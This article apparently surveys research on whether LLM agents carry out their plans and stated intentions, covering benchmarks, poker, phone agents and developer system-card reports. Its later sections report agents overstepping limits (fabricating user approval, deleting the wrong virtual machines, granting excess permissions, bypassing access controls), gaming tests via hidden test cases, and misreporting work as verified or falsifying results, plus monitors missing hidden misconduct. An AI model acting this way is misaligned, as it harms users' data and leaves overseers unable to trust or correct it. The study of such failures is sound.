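Agents can fail to complete even a good plan because they execute it poorly. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents plans of only about three subgoals each, based on experts' notes, for 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano, the best of three small models they tested, completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks.

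Much of the problem was that the agent had trouble operating the websites. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to go directly to a link led to pages that didn't exist. So when the agent leaves a plan unfinished, it is often because it couldn't do a step rather than because it decided to do something else.

The agent did worse with plans it wrote in ordinary prose, which averaged 5.5 subgoals, than with the human plans. It did nearly as well as with the human plans when it wrote in PDDL, a formal planning language that specifies what must be true before each step and what the step changes. Aghzal and colleagues also let the agent replan once after it had explored the site. The new plans resembled the human ones less, but the agent completed more of their subgoals. This fits the idea that agents struggle to follow early plans partly because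 they write them before knowing what they will find.

Some published figures can be mistaken for measures of how closely agents follow their own plans. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares an agent's steps with a human's solution, not with the agent's plan. An agent that wrote its full plan in advance matched 58% of the human's steps, compared with 82% for an agent that chose one step at a time. In one task, the plan left out a necessary change of travel mode to walking. An agent could follow such a plan perfectly and still score badly.

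### To-do lists in coding agents

Coding agents often keep their plans as to-do lists, which they update as they work. Anthropic's *Todo Lists*, a guide for developers, presents them as a way to organize complex tasks and show users how the work is progressing.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a list by running agents with and without it. In the runs with a list, the software prompted the model to write one at the start and showed the model the current version on every later turn. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified.

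| Model | Issues resolved, without → with list | Cost per issue, without → with list |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 |

The change in success was statistically significant only for the smallest model. That model ended 69% of its runs before editing any file when it had no list, compared with 28% when it had one. The list seems to have kept it working long enough to attempt a fix.

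For the two strongest models, the list mainly shortened the work after the fix. Nemotron-3 550B's median run fell from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the model spent less time checking its edits. Fan and colleagues consider those checks redundant because success barely changed. An agent with a list may stop once it has ticked off every item.

A to-do list can therefore change what an agent does, including when it stops. But the experiment measured success, cost and behavior in broad phases, not whether the agent carried out each item on its list.

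The plans that developers save with their code could provide evidence from everyday projects. According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), these plans most often describe the implementation steps, the files involved, and how to test the result. That is enough detail to compare many of them with the code the agent then wrote. However, few open-source projects publish such plans, and the code alone wouldn't show whether the agent ran the planned tests.

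## Whether the next action matches the intention just stated

An agent that abandons a ten-step plan may still do what it just said it would do next. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) formally defines a failure called "action mismatch", in which an action contradicts or doesn't fit the intent in the reasoning step just before it. To avoid this label, the action must also advance the task, so an agent that announced a useless search and then ran it could count as mismatched.

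Two studies measured the match more narrowly. In a poker game, fewer than 2% of actions differed from the stated decision, compared with 10% to 25% when agents operated phone apps.

### Poker players that announce their moves

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had three language models each play 200 hands of Texas Hold'em poker against copies of themselves. Poker is useful here because software can calculate a reasonable move for every decision and compare it with both what the agent said and what it did. Two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are small and reasoned in writing only when the prompt asked them to. The third, DeepSeek-Reasoner, is a reasoning model.

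To measure consistency, Wang told the agent to think step by step and then write a line stating its decision: fold (give up the hand), check (pass without betting), call (match the current bet) or raise. The agent then gave its move in a format the game software could read. The agent could therefore be inconsistent between its reasoning and its stated decision, or between its stated decision and its move.

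The link from decision to move almost never broke:

| Model | Mismatches, using the decision line | Mismatches, using free text | Responses where the free-text parser found a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | – | Under 1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so the free-text parser had almost nothing to parse. The model also wrote the decision line in only 62% of its responses, and the 1.4% figure covers just those responses.

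The middle columns differ so much because the parser searched the agent's prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and tended to take the last one it found. If an agent writes, "I should raise here. With a weaker hand, it would be best to call," and then raises, the parser picks out "call" and records a mismatch, even though the agent did what it had decided to do. Parsers like this often make this error because reasoning about a choice usually mentions the rejected options.

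Wang concludes that the higher rates are largely an artifact of the parser. A few of those mismatches could still reflect a real inconsistency between reasoning and decision, since an agent can argue for a raise in its prose, then write "call" on the decision line and call.

The low rates also come from an easy test. The decision line appears just before the move, in the same response, and the agent only has to repeat one of four words. The line doesn't include an amount, so an agent that meant to raise by a little but bet all its chips would count as consistent. By contrast, a coding agent that writes "I'll back up the database" still has to compose a command that does it.

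### Decisions that don't follow from the reasoning

Wang tested the link from reasoning to decision by having the agent write out its inputs and its rule. The inputs were equity, which is roughly the agent's chance of winning the hand, and pot odds, which compare the cost of calling with the size of the pot:

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

If the pot holds 15 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/(15 + 10), or 0.4. Calling then gains chips on average if the agent's chance of winning, its equity, is above 40%. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

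Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same move as the reference calculation in 62.1% of its 1,928 complete responses. Of the 653 errors Wang could analyze, the agent had misjudged its equity in 37.8%, and 28.8% were close calls. In the remaining 33.4%, the agent wrote down plausible inputs and the correct rule, then announced a decision that contradicted them.

In one of these cases, the agent gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. The rule required a raise when equity was above 0.217, but the agent decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents". It then called, so comparing the move with the stated decision would have shown no mismatch.

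In all but one of the 218 misapplications, the agent was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Arithmetic mistakes would presumably have produced errors in both directions. In the cautious cases, the stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, so most weren't near misses.

Wang suspected that the agent was letting qualitative doubts override the rule. To test this, Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and 96.4% of the remaining ones still erred toward caution. Including a similar rule in the prompt without asking the agent to show its work did not reliably bring its moves closer to the reference.

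The agent may also have had a better reason for caution than Wang's account suggests. The rule came from the prompt and is crude, since it requires a raise whenever equity beats the pot odds by even a small margin. An experienced player would often just call with a mediocre hand against several opponents, and the model may have learned this from writing about poker. The agent still contradicted itself by writing down a rule and then breaking it, but this isn't good evidence that it is timid in general.

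The problem also varies by model. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in 3.1% of its complete responses, compared with 11.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors came from poor equity estimates or close calls.

The same thing could happen to the database agent. It might write, "This migration deletes a column, so I need a backup. The change is small, though, so I'll run the migration now." If it then runs the migration, the action matches the last sentence, and the fault is in the reasoning that led to that sentence.

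### Knowing that a tool is needed

Researchers use "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model states or encodes the right choice and then acts otherwise. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgments about whether a task needed a tool with whether they called one. On tasks that all required an external tool, the version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning often judged that it needed a tool but didn't call one. This mismatch was 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse, in which the model judged that it didn't need a tool but called one anyway. For the reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points. A small difference can also occur when both mismatches are common, but the drop suggests that reasoning before acting helps a model act on its judgment.

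*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) instead used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to look for the judgment inside models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models' actions could contradict the probe even when it strongly indicated that a tool was or wasn't needed.

Neither result shows an agent stating one action and then taking another. If a model encodes the need for a calculator, never mentions that need, and answers from memory, it has made a mistake, but it never stated an intention to use the calculator.

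### Phone agents that describe the right action and miss

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate phone apps. At each step, the agent sees a screenshot, writes some reasoning, and outputs an action such as scrolling, typing or tapping at particular coordinates. The benchmarks supply a correct action for every step, so the team could score the reasoning and the action separately.

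Let aₙ be the agent's action at step n, cₙ its reasoning, f(cₙ) the action that the reasoning implies, and a*ₙ the correct action. The two measures are exact match (EM) and ground-truth alignment (GTA):

EMₙ = 1 if aₙ = a*ₙ, and 0 otherwise

GTAₙ = 1 if f(cₙ) = a*ₙ, and 0 otherwise

Both require the right type of action and the right details, such as the text to type. Together they give four possible outcomes:

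| | Action correct | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning correct** | Ideal | Execution gap |
| **Reasoning wrong** | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

The next table gives the percentage of steps with an execution gap, then the percentage with a reasoning gap.

| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
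| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Dong and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is turning correct reasoning into a precise action. An agent can correctly decide to tap the "confirm" button and then give coordinates that miss it.

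Web agents have a similar problem. Aghzal and colleagues found that agents often proposed invalid actions when they had to write out both the action and its target, but far less often when they could choose an action by its ID. The difficulty of writing an action in a valid form probably explains much of the difference between phone tasks and poker, where the stated decision is already in the form the software needs.

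When an agent announces one action and the trace shows another, the agent may have tried to tap the intended button and missed, or it may have switched to a different action without saying so. The two can look the same in the trace.

Some of the reasoning gaps are trivial. In one example, a user wants to hear podcasts in the New York Times app. The agent decides to tap the back button in the top left corner of the screen but instead presses the phone's own back key, which the benchmark lists as correct. Dong and colleagues count this as wrong reasoning followed by a correct action, though few users would care about the difference.

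Larger UI-TARS models did better, but it is unclear by how much. The team tested versions with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, on AndroidControl. They report that both gaps shrank as the model grew and that execution gaps still exceeded 10% at 72 billion. Those two claims conflict with their detailed results, which show execution gaps of only 9.2% for the 7-billion versions on the same benchmark. The 10% may refer to both gaps combined, which total about 12% at 7 billion. In the GUI-Owl family, however, the 32-billion model had larger gaps of both kinds than the 7-billion model on AITZ.

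### What the phone measures leave out

Together, the two gaps cover the 10% to 25% of steps on which the reasoning and the action disagreed and one of them was correct. They leave out disagreements in which both were wrong. Those steps are counted only as "both wrong", along with steps on which the agent followed a wrong plan. For example, if the right action is to open a menu and the agent says it will scroll down, the step counts as "both wrong" whether the agent then scrolls down or goes back.

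In one published case, a user asked for the best-rated table lamp on a shopping site, and the agent decided to close a discount pop-up first. It then tapped a point far from the correct one. The step gets the same score whether or not the tap hit the pop-up's close button, so the score doesn't show whether the action matched the intention. Steps where both the intention and the action were wrong made up 7% to 29% of the total, depending on the model and benchmark, so the true rate of disagreement could be considerably higher than the two gaps suggest.

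Inferring which action the reasoning implies adds more uncertainty. Dong and colleagues gave each piece of reasoning, with the screenshot and any history, to AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the six models they tested, and treated the action it chose as the implied one. Its judgments of whether the reasoning was correct matched human labels in 77% to 94% of cases, after the team had discarded cases that the annotators disagreed on or couldn't decide. The error rates of 6% to 23% are about as large as the gaps themselves.

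Because the evaluator sees the screen, it can also find the right button when the agent's reasoning is vague. The agent then gets credit for correct reasoning, and its missed tap counts as an execution gap. This may have inflated the execution gaps on CAGUI, a benchmark of Chinese apps. AgentCPM-GUI-8B chose the correct action on 91% of steps there, compared with 61% to 71% for the other five models. It had by far the smallest execution gap.

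A correctly written call can still change on the way to the system that runs it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) defines a "changed call" as one where the receiving system executes something other than the action the call denotes. For example, a shell may treat a dollar sign in a file name as the start of a variable and save a backup under a different name. An evaluator who compared the agent's intention only with the call as written would miss this change.

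### Refusing in text while making the call

An agent's text can also contradict its tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in regulated fields such as finance and law, along with requests that called for forbidden actions. All six sometimes refused in text but made the forbidden call anyway, in 1% to 28% of runs depending on the model and its system instructions.

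Counting only runs in which the model refused in text, the share with a forbidden call varies more widely, from 1% to 79%. GPT-5.2 had the highest share, with forbidden calls in 211 of 266 such runs under one set of instructions. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the overall rate for four of the six models, but 219 cases remained, or about 5% of runs.

These cases differ from a broken announcement because the statement came after the action. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the refusal in the model's final message, which followed all its tool calls. A model might have made a bad call and then a better decision, for example by fetching a record, noticing that it was confidential, and declining to share it. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility but argue that the call itself is the violation, since a real system would already have received the request. Either way, someone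 who read only the refusal could wrongly conclude that the agent had done nothing.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized in its reasoning that the request was improper and decided not to go along with it. It then reasoned that the tools' access controls would handle the matter, and made the forbidden calls. As in the poker game, the action fit the agent's last decision but not its earlier reasoning. By a rough keyword count, 62% of the cases that combined a refusal with a forbidden call followed this pattern of acknowledging a risk and then proceeding.

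### Mismatches as a share of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures in 1,642 traces from systems in which several agents work together. They used 14 types of failure, and "reasoning-action mismatch" accounted for 13.2% of the failures. The shares of the 14 types add up to about 100%, so this figure is a share of failures, not of traces or actions, and doesn't measure how often mismatches occur.

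The figure is also fairly rough, because it comes from a model judge whose agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.77, and the systems ran on models that are now old. The category is broad too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later classification, lists it as the nearest equivalent of two quite different faults, "undrawn conclusion" and "asserted capability". Neither name suggests an agent that announced one action and took another.

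### How consistent steps can add up to an abandoned plan

Agents rarely complete their longer plans, even though they do what they just said about 98% of the time. Small errors accumulate, but if they were independent, an agent that got 98% of steps right would still complete about 82% of its ten-step plans (0.98¹⁰).

Agents follow the plans they write for themselves much less reliably. On Mind2Web, the agents that Oota and colleagues tested followed only about a tenth of their eight- to ten-step plans all the way through, which for a ten-step plan implies a success rate of about 79% per step.

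An agent that acts on its stated intentions can still depart from its plan if it doesn't intend the planned step when the time comes. Let q be the probability that it forms the intention the plan calls for, and r the probability that its action matches that intention. The probability that it carries out a planned step is q × r. If r is 0.98 and the product is 0.79, q is about 0.81. The agent would act against its stated intention on 2% of steps and fail to form the planned intention on 19%.

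In the database example, the agent might first write, "I'll read the config file," and read it. The file looks fine, so the agent writes, "The settings are correct. I'll run the migration," and runs it. One table fails to update, so the agent writes, "I'll fix the script and try again," and does so. Finally, it says it will run the tests and runs them. Every action matches the sentence before it, but the agent never makes the backup or decides to skip it.

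This calculation is rough, because the figures come from different models and tasks. If r were 0.88, closer to the rates for phone agents, an agent would complete only 28% of ten-step plans even if it always intended the right step. Errors in carrying out intentions may therefore explain more of the loss on websites and phones. But these errors don't always make the agent skip a planned step. An agent that misses a button can see from the next screenshot that nothing happened and try again, and Oota and colleagues allow extra actions between planned steps.

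The evidence that agents depart from their plans because their intentions change is stronger in ALFWorld, where actions are short text commands, more like the poker moves than taps on a screen. Agents there followed at most about 1% of their eight- to ten-step plans. If their intentions had not changed, a 98% match at each step would predict more than 80%. Even allowing for runs that hit the action limit and matches that the verifier missed, most of the gap must come from intentions that the agents formed along the way. Some robots check each action against the sentence just before it, but that safeguard would approve every step of the database run above, including the migration without a backup.

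## Extra steps, skipped checks and substitutions in deployed agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks and games. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also used system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, to describe how their agents behaved in real work. Very few of these cases involve a written plan. The developers mostly compare an agent's actions with what the user asked for, which is a different standard. If a user authorizes three deletions and the agent writes a plan for six and carries it out, it has followed its plan but exceeded its instructions.

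### How the developers found the cases

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, draws on 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version inside the company. Anthropic had Claude search the transcripts for clear problems and for mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make, then grouped the problems into clusters. It published five examples, chosen partly for their severity, so only the cluster sizes give any idea of how often such problems occur.

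OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes three short summaries from an automated monitor of the company's internal traffic. They are about GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three related models. Because they are summaries rather than transcripts, it is sometimes unclear what the agent told the user before it acted.

### Actions nobody asked for

In one internal session, Mythos 5 made up a message in which the user approved a change to an experiment, then made the change. In another, a user asked it to publish an HTML document, and it also tried to overwrite a separate source file, but a classifier blocked the attempt. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged that the request covered the file "less explicitly", but the user hadn't authorized the overwrite at all. Anthropic estimates that each kind of behavior occurred in under 0.01% of the model responses it monitored.

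OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation, based on real internal tasks, in which a user asked for a helper that would run hourly, fix failing tests and submit the fixes for review. Astra built the helper but, without asking, gave it every available permission across its chat, source-control and task-system connections. The cards also report rare cases in which agents worked around access controls or other safeguards to finish a task.

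Extra work is sometimes welcome. In a test by Anthropic, a user asked for a median to be added to a script that wrongly counted missing ages as zero. Claude Opus 4.8 also corrected the existing mean, told the user that this went slightly beyond the request, and explained how to undo it. Mythos 5 left the zeros in, pointed out that they lowered both statistics, and offered a fix. Mythos 5 stayed closer to the request, but Anthropic considers its answer slightly weaker because it presented an obvious error as a convention. Opus 4.8 disclosed its change only after making it, which matters little when the user can restore the original line of code.

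OpenAI measured unrequested actions more systematically by putting agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. Every task could be completed safely. The company ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when the agent must stop for the user's approval.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without → with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without → with policy |
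|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Overall | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |

These rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary work, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes. Sol made four-fifths fewer unauthorized transactions when the policy in its instructions spelled out when to ask, so it probably often overstepped because it treated anything not forbidden as allowed. OpenAI gives the same explanation for misbehavior in coding sessions.

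The UK AI Security Institute found that explicit limits had a similar effect when it tested Astra on simulated security exercises. Astra acted against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

Reports from outside the laboratories are less detailed. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints from several developers that the model deleted files and whole databases without authorization. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence about what each user had permitted.

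### One resource or method in place of another

The clearest substitution in the system cards occurred after a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software) by name. When Sol couldn't find those names in the place it looked, it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected. It is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether Sol mentioned the swap before making it.

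The agent's only error was choosing the wrong machines, so an evaluator who labeled actions only by type would have missed it, as with the overly broad backup label described earlier.

An agent can also replace the method while keeping the goal. An Anthropic employee asked Mythos 5 to plan and make improvements to a website. The agent built its own screenshot tool, which risked taking over the user's browser. It noticed that the user was in a video meeting and reasoned that it should not interfere, but used the tool anyway. About 35 turns after settling on this approach, it found a note in its memory files that the user preferred Playwright, an existing browser-automation tool. Playwright then took the screenshots in a single run.

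The stored note was a standing instruction, so this case is closer than most to a departure from a given plan. It belongs to a cluster of 4 uses out of 886 in which the agent ignored an explicit instruction, a formatting rule or a required step. The employee had also asked for a plan, but Anthropic compares the agent's actions with the note, not with that plan.

Substituted methods also interfered with outside testing. METR, a research group that estimates how long models can work on their own, couldn't produce a clean score for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the model too often found shortcuts to the right answer, such as hidden test cases, instead of solving the problem. The estimate was 11.3 hours if the shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, as they would in a score based only on results.

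### Checks skipped though cheap

The largest cluster Anthropic published, with 41 of 886 uses, consists of unverified guesses stated as fact. In the example, an employee launched a software change and asked Mythos 5 to monitor it. The agent reported that the release looked healthy and an hour later still saw no reason to reverse it. It had been searching for one type of error while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. Once the problem was clear, the agent estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests were affected, but the true figure was around a million.

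The agent also blamed the release for an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the release. Another agent had supplied that claim, and comparing two timestamps would have shown it was false. Mythos 5 readily admitted these mistakes, but it admitted the one about the alert only after the user questioned its account.

This isn't quite a skipped step. The agent did check for errors, but too narrowly to support its conclusion.

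Mythos 5 also reported results for checks it had not run. While looking for bugs in a credential storage system, it opened a session to test whether two items with the same name could be confused, did nothing in the session, and still reported the confusion as a finding. When the user asked for proof, the agent looked at the session and confirmed that it was empty. Anthropic found that the agent made up key details like this in 3 of 886 uses. In its wider monitoring, Anthropic also caught Mythos 5 inventing the result of a checksum comparison, which tests whether a file has been altered, after the agent failed to find the official checksum online.

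In a separate test, a user quoted a teammate's slightly wrong command for an unfamiliar tool. Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the command first and correct it afterwards, while Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. Running a command before checking it is harmless with many commands, but not with one that deletes data.

### Work reported as done that was not

An Anthropic employee asked Mythos 5 to rebuild a revenue report. The agent did several checks without running the report, skipped the required trial run, and told the user the work was "verified end-to-end". The user immediately ran the report, and it failed. The agent then admitted it had relied on offline checks. Anthropic counted 16 such cases in the 886 uses, or 1.8%.

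A false report can be harder to detect when the result looks right. GPT-5.6 Sol updated an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When challenged, Sol found that the script assigned the known answer and that the cited integral had never produced it. OpenAI doesn't give a rate for this behavior.

Agents usually admit to such departures when asked. Anthropic tested this by giving Claude models problems whose answers they could find by accident in data they weren't supposed to use. In the vast majority of cases, a model that had seen the answer acknowledged it when asked directly. But even when the system prompt told Mythos 5 to report any leaked information, it didn't in about a quarter of episodes. All the models were less likely to mention the information when the prompt described using it as cheating.

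Follow-up questions are not completely reliable either. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

### What the rates are shares of

The published rates differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because they count different things.

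| Behavior | Model | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified guess stated as fact | Mythos 5 | 4.6% | 886 internal uses |
| Work wrongly reported as done or verified | Mythos 5 | 1.8% | 886 internal uses |
| Security-relevant fabrication | Mythos 5 | Under 0.01% | Monitored responses |
| Severe misbehavior | GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% | 54,218 simulated tasks |
| Milder misbehavior | GPT-6 Astra | 13.62% | 54,218 simulated tasks |

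Someone who delegates long tasks is more likely to encounter a behavior than a rate of "under 0.01%" of responses suggests, because a session can contain hundreds of responses. The session with the faulty release ran to more than 480 turns. If each response independently had a 0.01% chance of showing the behavior, it would appear in about 2% of sessions with 200 responses.

The denominators also include cases where the behavior couldn't have occurred. Some of the 886 uses presumably involved nothing to verify, so the share of completion claims that were false could be well above 1.8%. The counts are uncertain too, because Claude did the searching and Anthropic doesn't report how many of its findings were mistaken or how many problems it missed.

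OpenAI reserves its severe category for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Overstated confidence and exaggerated success usually count as mild. The monitor flagged mild misbehavior of all kinds in about one task in seven. A false report that a backup was made could count as mild, even though it might lead someone to run an irreversible migration.

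### Whether newer models deviate less

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unwanted actions in coding work more often than GPT-5.5, and attributes this partly to greater persistence. But a simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations predicted that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. Persistence may cause more harm when a model has tools and a long task.

OpenAI compared Sol with Astra on real internal coding tasks. It kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce the final turn while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

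Some of that gap could come from the monitor, which detects misbehavior by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct, so the monitor may miss more of it. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness didn't shrink the gap, which suggests that openly expressed suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the card, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from flags on mundane tasks. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the narrower claim that Astra oversteps less often in routine coding.

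Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, published three months after the one for Mythos 5, reports fewer reckless actions in internal use. Anthropic credits both better alignment and stronger controls on destructive tools, so the model itself may have improved less than the drop suggests. The largest group of remaining incidents involves Claude destroying its own work. In automated tests, the new model was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but Anthropic's staff still found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and exaggerated how complete its work was.

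## Whether the written plan causes the actions

An agent can match its plan perfectly even if the plan has no effect on it, because it would have taken the same steps anyway. This becomes visible only when the plan includes an unusual step. If a developer adds "copy the backup to a second disk" to a migration plan, an agent that acts on the plan will make the copy, while one that acts from habit will run the migration as it always does.

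### How habit can produce a match

An agent's actions can match its plan even when the plan has no influence on them. If an agent writes "back up the database" in 95% of its plans and makes a backup in 95% of its runs, and the two are independent, plan and action still agree about the backup in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of runs. Devstral-small came close to this independence in the bug-fixing experiments, where it kept roughly the same workflow after the researchers deleted its plan.

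Text and action can also have a common cause inside the model. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, and in some cases it succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. They then altered the model's internal activity along the direction associated with the decision, which flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice, and in those cases the same internal change had produced both the text and the action.

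The software around a model can also create such habits. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes how an agent's surrounding prompt creates a general tendency to call tools, which the content of a request can suppress.

When a model already prefers an action before writing its plan, a match between the two isn't enough to show that the plan caused the action. The plan may still affect what the model does, because the preference can change during reasoning.

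### Changing the text and nothing else

Let r be the text an agent wrote, r′ a different text, and x everything else in its context. To test whether the text matters, researchers compare the probability of an action a under the two texts:

P(a | x, r) and P(a | x, r′)

The model, the task and the history stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the text.

In the database example, a researcher could replace "I'll back up the database first" with "I'll run the migration now" and let the agent continue. The text controlled the agent's next action if it runs the migration, but not if it still makes the backup. The agent might also do something that neither text mentions, in which case the edit may just have disrupted its behavior. The most informative tests therefore specify in advance which action the new text should produce.

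### Reasoning swapped between two histories

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran such a test in a small simulated file system. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive and must never touch a locked one. The first message lists which files are locked. Occasionally, a background job flips the lock on one file and announces which file it changed, but not whether it is now locked, so the agent has to work out the current state from the history.

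For the swap, Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. The model wrote reasoning for each history. They then swapped the reasoning within each pair, and the model chose its next command. The table shows in how many pairs the model moved the file.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, 114 pairs: file locked / unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, 104 pairs: file locked / unlocked |
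|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 18 | 9 / 31 |
| Written for this version | 0 / 45 | 0 / 41 |
| Written for the other version | 43 / at most 2 | 41 / at most 2 |

With the swapped reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of the 114 pairs, almost as many as the 45 in which it moved the unlocked file after its own reasoning. The reasoning therefore almost completely determined whether the model moved the file, even though the history showed that the file was locked.

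Changing only a fact in the reasoning had almost no effect. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the move changed in one pair. The model appears to act on the conclusion, such as "so I'll move this file", without checking it against the earlier facts. If plans work the same way, correcting a false assumption in a plan may not help unless someone also corrects the step that depends on it.

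The effect varied by model in a second set of pairs, where the file's lock had flipped since the start. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 4 with its own. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved it with either text, doing so in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 7 with its own.

### Reasoning transplanted between positions in a maze

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid, reasons, and moves left, right, up or down.

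The team took the grid from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They then made the model choose immediately. Across 396 such combinations, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the added reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid.

The ranges cover transplants of three lengths, the shortest about a tenth of the original reasoning. In its own runs, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning, so the decisions in the transplant test may have been unusually clear-cut.

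In a separate experiment, Okcu and colleagues measured how the influence of text changes as the model settles on a move. They stopped the reasoning at various points and added one sentence stating that the model's current second choice was correct.

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Cases in which the model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
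| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

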